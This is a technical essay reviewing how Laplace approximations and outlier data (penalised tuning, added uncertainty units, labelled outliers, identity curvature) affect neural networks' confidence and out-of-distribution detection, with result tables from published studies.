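On CIFAR-10, the plain network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs. With the Laplace approximation, its confidence on noise was close to 50%, and it was almost always more confident about the photographs. The theory predicts this when the variance is large enough. By the two-class formula, a confidence of 50.6% means the standard deviation was more than 60 times the logit.

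Confidence on familiar photographs also fell by 20 points, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Some of that drop corrected real overconfidence. The paper does not give the accuracy of the two-class networks, but temperature scaling is a rough guide because it fits confidence to held-out labels. It gave a confidence of 90.5%, which suggests that the Laplace version was underconfident by about 14 points. By the same measure, the digit network was underconfident by about 21 points. Validation tuning alone would not be expected to widen the posterior that far.

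The digit result, a mean confidence of 79.4%, is lower than the entropy version of the objective allows. With two classes and λ = 0.25, the penalty can raise the average validation loss by at most 0.17. A mean confidence of 79.4% implies a loss of at least 0.23, and the plain network's loss was probably close to zero, since temperature scaling raised its confidence. Perhaps Kristiadi and colleagues used the variant with a uniform target, which has no such limit, or searched a range that left out large values of α.

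### More classes, and a failure on digits

When Kristiadi and colleagues included all the classes, they multiplied the noise by 2,000 and also tested Laplace approximations over all layers. The plain networks were at least 98.7% confident on this noise.

| | Familiar, plain network | Familiar, last-layer | Familiar, all-layer KFAC | Noise, last-layer | Noise, all-layer KFAC | AUROC, last-layer | AUROC, all-layer KFAC |
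|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| House numbers | 98.5% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The 17.4% confidence for CIFAR-10 is about as low as this test could go. The predictions averaged 100 draws of the last layer's weights, and each draw gives nearly all the probability to one class when the input is far from the training data. Even if each of the ten classes were equally likely to be that class, the most frequent one would get about 15 of the 100 draws, which gives a confidence of about 15%.

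On digits, last-layer Laplace barely changed the plain network's confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian's variances were too small compared with the trained weights, perhaps because of the architecture or the training procedure. Their appendix supports the training explanation. They repeated the test on a digit network trained with outlier exposure, which trains the network itself to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers. Last-layer Laplace then lowered confidence on the scaled noise from 99.9% to 66.0%.

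The penalty could miss this failure because the tuning noise was not scaled up. Suppose a two-class network without bias terms has a logit of 0.5 on an unscaled noise image, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its confidence is 62%, and the entropy is already 96% of its maximum, so lowering α would barely change the penalty. If the image is multiplied by 2,000, the logit grows to 1,000 and its standard deviation to 200, which raises confidence to 99.97%.

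The all-layer version also includes uncertainty about the earlier layers, which was apparently enough on digits. It lowered confidence on familiar digits by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the last-layer version. On the other three datasets, it made the network more confident on noise and less confident on familiar images than last-layer Laplace did, so covering more weights did not reliably help. A diagonal approximation over all layers did worst on digits, with 84.5% confidence on familiar images and 84.9% on noise.

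### Outliers of ordinary size

The same networks also saw images from other datasets, without any scaling.

| Trained on → tested on | Confidence, plain network | Confidence, temperature scaling | Confidence, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, plain network | AUROC, temperature scaling | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits → letters | 82.3% | 87.6% | 70.2% | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
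| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 → scenes | 74.5% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 64.1% | 43.4% | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 53.5% | 49.2% | 42.7% | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |

Last-layer Laplace lowered confidence by 11 to 27 points but raised AUROC by at most 0.03, and by only 0.006 for the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers. Variance evidently increased only a little more for these outliers than for the familiar images.

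Temperature scaling uses no outliers and does not model uncertainty in the weights, yet on that pair it produced about half the fall in confidence and half the gain in AUROC. Much of the improvement on ordinary photographs may therefore come from correcting general overconfidence.

Last-layer Laplace did much worse on noise chosen to mislead the network. Kristiadi and colleagues changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the plain network as confident as possible. Last-layer Laplace stayed 97.6% to 100% confident on these images, and AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.325. Like the images used for tuning, these were noise with valid pixel values, but the changes had raised their logits, and an α suited to ordinary noise left too little variance to offset the increase.

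Low confidence can also come from outlier exposure on near outliers but from the Laplace approximation on far-away ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure was only 10.8% confident on house numbers, and adding a last-layer Laplace approximation barely changed this (10.9%). On noise scaled by 2,000, the same network was 99.1% confident, and the Laplace approximation lowered this to 25.0%.

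### The comparison missing from the 2020 paper

The tuning outliers and the far-away test outliers were both uniform noise and differed only in scale, so the far-away tests favoured the penalty, although it still failed on the digits. The photographs and letters are a fairer test of whether tuning on noise carries over to other outliers, and separation improved only slightly on them.

The baselines are a bigger problem. The plain network and temperature scaling use neither a Laplace approximation nor outlier data, so comparing them with the proposed method cannot separate the effects of the two. The penalty's effect could be isolated by fitting the same Laplace approximation to the same network and choosing α once with λ = 0.25 and once with λ = 0, which would take no retraining. Kristiadi and colleagues do not report this comparison in the main text or the appendices, nor do they vary λ.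 They therefore argue for the claim about validation tuning that Daxberger and colleagues say the paper "found", but do not show it experimentally.

Two side experiments give some indication of how much the penalty contributed. In one, Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process and trained it together with the rest of the network (deep kernel learning). They describe no outlier tuning for these models, yet confidence on noise scaled by 2,000 was only 43% to 59%, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But on ordinary photographs, these models were often as confident as the plain networks or more so. The CIFAR-10 version was 77.9% confident on scenes, against 74.5% for the plain network. So a model with uncertainty in its last layer can avoid most overconfidence far from the training data without a penalty, though a Gaussian process may behave differently from a Laplace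 approximation.

The other experiment kept the penalty but removed the curvature. On small artificial datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues gave every last-layer weight the same variance and tuned it with the penalised objective. Confidence far from the training data stayed below 100%, but the uncertainty near the data no longer followed the data's shape. In a Laplace approximation, the curvature provides that shape, while the penalty can only influence the posterior's overall width.

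### A closer comparison

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested a different method in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, but two of their baselines nearly provide the missing comparison. Both are last-layer Laplace approximations of the same wide residual network. One uses the α implied by the weight decay used in training. For the other, they tuned α with the outlier penalty, this time using small ImageNet photographs instead of noise.

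The table shows averages over six outlier sets for each network. The last two columns give the false positive rate, the share of outliers accepted as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| | Accuracy, plain network | Familiar, α from weight decay | Familiar, α with penalty | Outliers, α from weight decay | Outliers, α with penalty | False positives, α from weight decay | False positives, α with penalty |
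|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 78.7% | 61.0% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| House numbers | 97.1% | 98.5% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 47.3% | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.6% | 70.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 53.4% | 46.5% | 78.3% | 75.4% |

On CIFAR-10, penalised tuning lowered confidence on outliers by 28 points and halved the false positive rate, while confidence on familiar images fell by about 6 points. Changing α alone can therefore make the same trained network much less confident on outliers.

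The penalty may not have caused all of that, because the comparison has no version tuned only on held-out labels. The α from weight decay left the CIFAR-10 network slightly overconfident on familiar images, so tuning on labels alone would also have lowered α, but probably only until confidence was near the network's 95% accuracy. With penalised tuning, confidence fell to 90.6%, and the house-number network's confidence also ended about 5 points below its accuracy. On these two datasets, the penalty very likely made α lower than tuning on labels alone would have.

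On CIFAR-100, the penalty may have added very little. Penalised tuning left confidence on familiar images at 75.7%, almost equal to the accuracy, and tuning on validation data without outliers is meant to produce roughly the same match. Temperature scaling of the plain network, which also uses no outliers, lowered confidence on outliers to 48.2%, compared with 46.5% with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered it only to 60.5%, about 18 points above the result with the penalty.

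The averages also hide large differences between outlier sets. For the CIFAR-10 network, these are the results for each set:

| Outliers | Confidence, α from weight decay | Confidence, α with penalty | AUROC, α from weight decay | AUROC, α with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 79.5% | 30.7% | 0.936 | 0.994 |
| Smoothed noise | 59.6% | 35.5% | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Clothing pictures | 66.5% | 40.4% | 0.949 | 0.970 |
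| House numbers | 67.7% | 42.1% | 0.949 | 0.969 |
| Scenes | 73.4% | 51.3% | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 56.6% | 0.901 | 0.902 |

Uniform noise alone accounts for half of the fall in the average false positive rate. Confidence on CIFAR-100 images fell by 21 points, but AUROC hardly changed, as one would expect if these images have features much like those of CIFAR-10. Separation sometimes got worse. The false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 7.6% for the digit network on smoothed noise, and from 29.8% to 33.0% for the house-number network on clothing pictures.

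The calibration errors reported in the two papers are a poor guide to how much penalised tuning harms predictions on familiar inputs. In the first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues report that last-layer Laplace cut expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 from 13.1% to 3.6%, as low as temperature scaling did. But these figures do not seem to follow the usual definition of ECE, which weights each bin of predictions by its size. In the second paper, the plain digit network has an accuracy of 99.7% and a mean confidence of 99.8%, so its ECE could be at most 0.5% under that definition, yet Kristiadi and colleagues report 13.8%. They may have given nearly empty bins as much weight as full ones. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a safer measure.

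### Other evidence

Daxberger and colleagues used the same architecture, weight decay and training length for the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, so the papers can be roughly compared. On the three outlier sets that both papers used, mean confidence was 50.0% with the penalty, 69.0% with the laplace library's default settings and 55.7% with the empirical Fisher. Changing the curvature estimate therefore reduced confidence by a similar amount, apparently without outlier data. Mean AUROC was 0.934 with the penalty and 0.924 with the empirical Fisher. The networks came from separate training runs, so small differences mean little.

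There seems to be no independent replication that changes only the penalty. The original researchers moved on to stronger uses of outlier data. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) acknowledges in its abstract that Bayesian networks tend to detect outliers less well than non-Bayesian methods, and suggests that the reason is the lack of outlier data in training. Penalised tuning has not become standard practice either. Pal and Rai (2026) mention choosing α with a validation set or the evidence, but not with outliers.

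## Can outlier data do more than tune one number?

Penalised tuning can use thousands of outlier images, but only to choose a single number. The posterior variance along a direction of curvature h is 1/(h + α), so lowering α widens the posterior in every direction, and directions with equal curvature have equal variance. Suppose the training data don't constrain two weights, one on a "static" feature that only noise images have and one on a "fog" feature that some ordinary photographs have. The user would like a wide posterior for the static weight and a narrow one for the fog weight, but both have zero curvature, so any α gives both a variance of 1/α. A separate α for each layer doesn't help if both weights are in the same layer.

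Kristiadi and colleagues tried two ways to use outlier data for more than tuning one number. One adds hidden units that change only the network's uncertainty, and the other labels the outliers and trains the network on them.

### Hidden units that change only the uncertainty

In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, Kristiadi and colleagues add new units to the hidden layers of a trained network. The table shows the weights between one layer and the next. "Free" weights can take any value.

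| | From original units | From added units |
|---|---|---|
| To original units | trained weights | 0 |
| To added units | free | free |
| To the logits | trained weights | 0 |

An added unit can affect only other added units, so the original units compute the same values as before. The logits don't depend on the added units either, so the trained network's output stays the same whatever the free weights are.

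The zeros are only the centre of the Gaussian, however, and the Laplace approximation gives each of these weights a variance as well. For last-layer Laplace with two classes, let uⱼ(x) be the value of added unit j. The derivative of the logit in that unit's output weight is uⱼ(x), even though the weight is zero. With a diagonal posterior, the logit's variance becomes

v(x) + Σⱼ uⱼ(x)² / (hⱼ + α)

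where hⱼ is the curvature in the output weight. The original weights keep their derivatives and their curvature, so v(x) does not change, and the added terms are never negative. The units can therefore raise the variance but not lower it.

An ideal unit is off for every familiar input and strongly on for outliers. In toy layer B, evidence maximisation gave α = 10.1 and left the network 99.6% confident on the original outlier. Adding a unit with a value of 10 on that outlier lowers the confidence to 93.5%, and a value of 30 lowers it to 73.1%. Confidence on familiar inputs does not change, because the unit is off there. Adding such a unit also leaves the evidence unchanged, so the evidence cannot be used to choose which unit to add.

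Added units might also help with feature collapse. Their input comes from the layer before the final features, so they could respond to a difference between a fox and a dog that the final features have lost, if the earlier layer still contains it.

The enlarged network is usually not quite at a peak of its posterior. The slope of the log-loss with respect to each new output weight is the sum of the prediction errors on the training examples, each multiplied by the unit's value, and this sum need not be zero. Retuning α after training causes a similar mismatch between the weights and the peak.

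### Training the units

To train the free weights, Kristiadi and colleagues minimise the difference between two average entropies:

average of H(xᵢ) over familiar inputs − average of H(x̃ⱼ) over outliers

The covariance depends on the units, so it is recomputed at every training step. To save time, training uses a rough diagonal estimate from a single batch of data, while the final predictions use a Kronecker-factored estimate. Training 512 units for ten passes through 2,000 validation images took about 20 seconds. The outliers were small ImageNet photographs for image classifiers and uniform noise for regression.

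The first entropy and the negative log-likelihood of the labels are not quite interchangeable, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that using the latter instead would give the same result because the units leave predictions unchanged. If a network is 97% confident and 95% accurate, the log-likelihood rewards a small drop in confidence, whereas the entropy term penalises it.

They added units to last-layer Laplace approximations, setting α either to the value implied by weight decay or to the value from penalised tuning. The results are averages over six outlier sets.

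| | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on outliers, α from weight decay | 78.7% | 72.1% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
| … with added units | 46.0% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 41.0% |
| Confidence on outliers, α with penalty | 61.0% | 47.3% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| … with added units | 56.9% | 52.1% | 35.1% | 33.1% |
| False positives, α from weight decay | 4.9% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 78.3% |
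| … with added units | 5.8% | 21.1% | 39.5% | 71.9% |
| False positives, α with penalty | 5.8% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 75.4% |
| … with added units | 4.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 68.4% |

Compared with plain Laplace, the units lowered confidence on outliers for all four networks and reduced false positives for three. But on CIFAR-10, changing α alone did much more than adding units alone, even though both used the same ImageNet outliers. The entropy loss may be partly responsible, because it penalizes any drop in confidence on familiar images, even one that would correct overconfidence.

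In CIFAR-10 detection, almost four fifths of the drop in the average false positive rate came from one outlier set, uniform noise, where the units cut the rate from 73.9% to 31.3%. On CIFAR-100 images, the rate fell only from 59.7% to 58.7%.

In the house-number network with penalised α, the units raised confidence from 47.3% to 52.1% on outliers and from 91.8% to 95.9% on familiar images. Extra variance alone would not normally raise confidence, and Kristiadi and colleagues do not explain the increase. Their proof about variance covers only networks with one output and a diagonal posterior.

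They also write that the units do not make networks underconfident on familiar data. This is roughly true for plain Laplace, where the CIFAR-10 network with added units was 96.2% confident and 94.9% accurate, but its confidence fell to 83.4% when penalised α was also used. For a digit network trained with outlier exposure, adding units reduced confidence on familiar digits from 99.4% to 71.5%.

In regression, the units raised uncertainty mainly on outliers, where it was needed. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the average predicted standard deviation rose by 3% on test data and nearly fivefold on outliers. However, the test outliers were uniform noise from the same range as the training outliers, so this result doesn't show whether the units would also raise uncertainty on other kinds of outliers.

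### Four ways to label an outlier

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds a second term to the usual training loss, the log-loss on outliers against a uniform target:

−(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ(x̃)

Outlier Exposure, unlike penalised tuning or added units, can change the original features, so the network can learn to separate inputs it previously treated alike. However, Bayesian inference requires a likelihood, and a loss term is not automatically one.

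In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi and colleagues propose four likelihoods for outliers. The table leaves out constants that do not depend on the weights.

| Method | Label of outlier x̃ | Term added to the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None class | an extra class, C + 1 | log p_C+1(x̃) |
| Soft labels | the vector (1/C, …, 1/C) | −Σₖ log Γ(κ pₖ(x̃)) |
| Mixed labels | the vector (1/C, …, 1/C) | −Σₖ log Γ(κ pₖ(x̃)) |
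| Outlier Exposure likelihood | every ordinary class, once each | Σₖ log pₖ(x̃) |

The none-class method gives the network another output and trains it as an ordinary classifier with C + 1 classes.

The soft-label method treats every label as a vector of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such vectors. Its mean is the network's prediction, and the user sets its concentration κ. For a label vector y, the log-likelihood is

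log Γ(κ) − Σₖ log Γ(κpₖ) + Σₖ (κpₖ − 1) log yₖ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. (The printed formula leaves out the sum in the middle term.) For the uniform vector, the last term is constant because the pₖ add up to 1. The rest is largest when all the pₖ are equal, so the likelihood favours uniform predictions on outliers.

An ordinary label vector has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The Dirichlet likelihood takes the logarithm of each entry, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so training with soft labels requires slightly altered labels for familiar inputs. Mixed labels avoid this by using the Dirichlet likelihood only for outliers and the ordinary likelihood for everything else.

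The fourth method copies each outlier once for each class and gives each copy a different class label, so with 100 classes, each outlier becomes 100 labelled examples. The resulting log-likelihood is the Outlier Exposure term multiplied by a constant. (The printed formula for the negative log-likelihood is missing a minus sign.)

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, derive another likelihood from how people build datasets. Suppose S annotators label an image independently, and the dataset keeps it only if they all agree. If each annotator chooses class k with probability pₖ, the probability of rejection is

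1 − Σₖ pₖ^S

With two classes and ten annotators, the probability that the annotators don't all agree on a label is 9.6% if one class has probability 0.99 and 99.8% if both have 0.5. An outlier then counts as an image that the annotators rejected because they disagreed. An extra learned constant adjusts for the proportion of outliers in the training data.

### Outliers in the evidence

An unlabelled outlier leaves the evidence unchanged because the probabilities of its possible labels add up to 1. Once the outlier has a label z, only the probability of that label counts:

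∫ p(labels | w) p(z | x̃, w) p(w | α) dw

The extra factor depends on the weights, so the outlier now affects the evidence. In the Laplace formula, the outlier adds its own log-likelihood and curvature, and retraining with it changes ŵ. The result is a true marginal likelihood, unlike the sum of the evidence and an entropy penalty.

Labelled outliers work differently from the penalty, as layer B shows. As in the penalty examples, suppose the outlier has a feature of 5 in the undetermined direction and a familiar input has 0.5. We add 100 copies of the outlier, each with both labels (the fourth method), and retrain the undetermined weight while keeping the other ten weights and their curvature fixed.

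| | Without outliers | With labelled outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined weight | 0 | −1.2 |
| Its posterior variance | 0.099 | 0.0008 |
| α from MacKay's rule | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Confidence on familiar input | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Confidence on outlier | 98.4% | 50% |

Penalised validation tuning gave confidences of 98.6% and 65.9% for these two inputs. It lowered confidence by widening the posterior, whereas the labels move the weight until the outlier's logit is close to zero and then narrow the posterior around that weight. The number of copies also matters less with labels. Ten labelled outliers lower confidence to 55%, while ten outliers in the penalised evidence left it at 98.4%.

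Wang and Aitchison describe this as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the weights are known. For example, someone who must label a picture of a radio as a cat or a dog knows what it shows but can only guess at random.

This method requires retraining. If we kept the old weights in layer B and added only the outliers' curvature, α would rise to 10.6 and the posterior would narrow in the outlier's direction. The network's confidence on the outlier would rise from 98.4% to 99.2%.

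Kristiadi and colleagues did not test evidence maximisation with labelled outliers. They chose α using the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and labels) on validation data.

### Results with labelled outliers

In the image experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues again used small ImageNet photographs as training outliers. They fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to all layers. They chose this crude method to see whether outlier data could make it competitive. The table gives false positive rates averaged over six sets of test outliers.

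| | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 17.7% | 69.4% | 22.4% | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 10.6% | 61.4% | 10.1% | 32.3% | 73.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 5.4% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Laplace | 19.4% | 68.7% | 17.1% | 53.6% | 81.3% |
| Laplace, none class | 6.6% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 47.4% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 38.5% | 60.9% |
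| Laplace, mixed labels | 5.5% | 14.3% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 52.5% |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 5.4% | 17.0% | 1.1% | 23.3% | 53.9% |

Labelled outliers improved detection far more than the Laplace approximation did. Outlier Exposure and the Laplace version that uses its likelihood differ by at most one percentage point on every dataset. The none class did better than Outlier Exposure on four of the five datasets, but the tables include no single non-Bayesian network with a none class, so that class may account for all of the improvement. Adding a none class to the ensemble lowered its rate to 17.0% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on CIFAR-100, better than any Laplace version.

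The Laplace approximation did help on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, the Outlier Exposure network's mean confidence was 8.4 points above its accuracy, and the Laplace version with the same likelihood reduced this gap to 2.7 points. It also reduced overconfidence far from the data in a two-dimensional example, as it had on scaled-up noise.

The labels hardly helped with the nearest outliers. For the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images, the false positive rate was 61.4% with plain Laplace, 59.6% with the none class and 57.8% with Outlier Exposure. The ensemble, which used no outlier data, had the lowest rate at 52.5%.

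Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a small text network that sorts questions by type. Laplace with a none class cut the average false positive rate from 96.4% to 0%, but accuracy at sorting the questions fell from 75.9% to 43.4%. With the Outlier Exposure likelihood, the false positive rate was also 0% and accuracy was 68.1%.

Wang and Aitchison used a sampling method instead of a Laplace approximation to compare their likelihood with Outlier Exposure and with a Bayesian network trained without outliers. With house numbers as the test outliers, their CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.933 for Outlier Exposure and 0.904 for the other Bayesian network. This suggests that combining Bayesian inference with outlier data can work better than using either alone. However, their method also changes the likelihood, so its advantage over Outlier Exposure may not come from Bayesian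 inference.

### Objections to labelled outliers

A Bayesian could object that the labels are invented, since nobody observed a uniform label or saw one photograph belong to every class. Kristiadi and colleagues accept that some of their methods are heuristics and consider the none class the cleanest. An image can in fact belong to none of the classes, and Wang and Aitchison's rejected images have a similar justification. But ImageNet contains many dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so some of its photographs would be falsely labeled "none" unless someone removed them.

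Another way to include outliers would be to treat the Outlier Exposure term as part of the prior. Some approximate inference methods would then be harder to implement, and the prior would depend on data, which Kristiadi and colleagues call controversial. They avoid both problems by putting outliers in the likelihood. The user still decides how many outliers to include, and each one counts as an independent observation in the evidence.

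Choosing the outliers is harder. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to find suitable ones for specialised tasks such as medical analysis. For ordinary images and text, they recommend large, varied collections, and they note that their likelihoods would work with any better outlier set that others develop.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a none class generalises. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the none class. The network detected bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

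Outlier training can also make a network worse at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images whose style or quality had changed but whose labels still applied. Kristiadi and colleagues found that adding a "none" class gave worse calibration on corrupted photographs than their other methods did. They suggest that the added class takes probability from the correct class even when the object is recognisable.

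### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between Outlier Exposure and Laplace networks trained on outliers, but recent work has tested parts of it.

Li and colleagues argue that weight uncertainty is the wrong signal for outliers because it shrinks as training data accumulate. When they fitted last-layer Laplace to fixed image features for three classes, detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching the plain network's performance. Their argument is strongest for directions that more data would determine. In a direction that no training input uses, such as the one in layer B, the variance stays at 1/α however large the dataset is.

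In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian detection scores did better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks when the training set had at most 5,000 images of digits or CIFAR-10 photographs.

Other work has changed how the variance differs between inputs. *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel* (2026) trains a second network to reproduce the kernel of a linearised Laplace approximation, the function that determines how strongly predictions for two inputs vary together. Deliberately biasing this kernel improved outlier detection significantly, so the closest copy of the Laplace approximation did not detect outliers best.

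Non-Bayesian methods also use outlier labels. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods for classifying plant diseases, including an outlier class and Outlier Exposure. It treats the outlier class as a rough upper limit on achievable performance, because that method assumes the user already has labelled examples of the outliers the model will encounter.

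## Can the correction work without a dataset of outliers?

A method can work without validation labels, a collected set of outliers, or outliers of any kind. Descriptions of Laplace approximations tend to conflate these three cases.

| How the user chooses α | Validation labels | Collected outliers | Synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence maximisation | no | no | no |
| Validation tuning with a penalty on ImageNet photographs | yes | yes | no |
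| Validation tuning with a penalty on noise | yes | no | yes |
| Evidence with a penalty on noise | no | no | yes |

Evidence maximisation is the only method in the table that needs no outliers, but the evidence contains no information about them. A method that uses no outliers must get its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs from an assumption about either the weights or the function that the network computes.

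### Outliers made by a computer

Uniform noise is easy to produce because a program draws every pixel at random. Blurring the noise gives smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in photographs. Adversarial noise starts from random pixels and changes them to make the network as confident as possible. A generative model trained on the familiar images can produce outliers that look more natural than any of this noise.

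Only uniform noise has been tested much as tuning data for α, and the benefits carried over poorly to other outliers. In the 2020 tests described earlier, tuning on it barely improved the separation of photographs and letters and left the networks almost certain of their predictions on adversarial noise. No published study seems to compare tuning α on uniform, smoothed, adversarial and generated images separately.

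Smoothed noise would probably improve only modestly on uniform noise. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned α on ImageNet photographs, their CIFAR-10 network's confidence on smoothed noise was much closer to its confidence on uniform noise than to that on CIFAR-100 images.

Toy layer B shows why the choice matters. As before, a familiar input has a feature of 0.5 in the undetermined direction, plain noise has 5, and both have a logit of 6. Suppose an adversary raises the noise's logit to 20, and a photograph from another dataset has a logit of 6 and a feature of only 1 in that direction. The network is right on every held-out input, and λ is 0.25.

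| α tuned on | α | Familiar input | Plain noise | Adversarial noise | Other photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 10.1 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Plain noise | 0.12 | 98.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 0.047 | 96.5% | 60.2% | 79.7% | 87.4% |
| Other photograph | 0.040 | 95.9% | 59.4% | 78.1% | 86.0% |

Tuning α on plain noise stops once the network's confidence on noise is low, but at that point its confidence on the photograph is still 94.5%. Tuning on adversarial noise gives nearly the same α as tuning on the photograph would. This is a coincidence, because α depends on how far the adversary raised the logit and not on anything about photographs.

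Generated images, by contrast, can be too similar to familiar ones. If the generator is very good, its images have the same features as familiar images, so the penalty lowers confidence on both equally. A useful generator would have to produce images that are unfamiliar but not too unfamiliar, and the user would need some idea of the real outliers to judge that.

### Throwing the curvature away

The remaining methods leave out the penalty and change the posterior instead. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023), in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the simplest change. They fit a last-layer Laplace approximation, choose α by maximising the ordinary log evidence (with the curvature included), and then set the curvature to zero. The covariance becomes

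Σ = I/α

so all the weights have the same variance. The name is slightly misleading, because a curvature equal to the identity matrix would give a variance of 1/(1 + α). The method also doesn't quite avoid validation data, since the published procedure estimates the curvature from validation batches.

With this covariance, every class's logit has the variance ‖φ(x)‖²/α, where φ(x) holds the last-layer features. For two classes and no bias term, the logit after division by the Laplace factor is

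‖ŵ‖ ‖φ‖ |cos θ| / √(1 + π‖φ‖²/(8α))

where θ is the angle between the features and the weights. When the features are short, their length matters. When they are long, the length cancels and only the angle is left. The method is therefore a kind of temperature scaling in which the temperature depends on the input. No direction counts as more familiar than any other.

Zhdanov and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 networks, with three training runs per dataset. In their benchmark, "near" outliers resemble the training classes and "far" outliers show unrelated subjects, but all are images of ordinary size. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

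| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.817 | 0.889 |
| Laplace, Gauss-Newton | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
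| Identity curvature | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Curvature zero from the start | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.807 | 0.898 |

Identity curvature beat the empirical Fisher version by 0.006 at most, and on ImageNet-200 the plain network did better than every Laplace version. On both CIFAR datasets, the KFAC scores match the plain network's almost exactly, which suggests that evidence maximisation left the posterior too narrow to change them much, as in toy layer B.

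In the last row, Zhdanov and colleagues skipped the curvature fit and ran the evidence step with H = 0. The two middle terms of the log evidence then cancel, leaving −(α/2)‖ŵ‖² as the only term that depends on α. This term is highest at α = 0, where the posterior is infinitely wide. The value of α in this row must therefore depend on where the gradient steps started and when they stopped. Yet this version beat the main one in four of the six columns, so the evidence can hardly explain why the method works.

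A test with fixed values of α supports the same conclusion. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.903 at α = 1 to 0.899 at 3, 0.891 at 5 and 0.888 at 7. Evidence maximisation set α to 2.76. A smaller α would have detected outliers slightly better, but there was no basis in the training labels for picking one.

In layer B, curvature helps separate noise from the familiar input. Removing it at α = 10.1 lowers confidence on plain noise from 98.4% to 96.1%, but also lowers confidence on the familiar input from 99.6% to 97.7%. Keeping the curvature and reducing α to 4.1 gives the same 96.1% on noise and leaves the familiar input at 99.6%. Real outliers presumably often don't stand out this clearly in directions of low curvature, because if they did, identity curvature should have lost to the standard methods.

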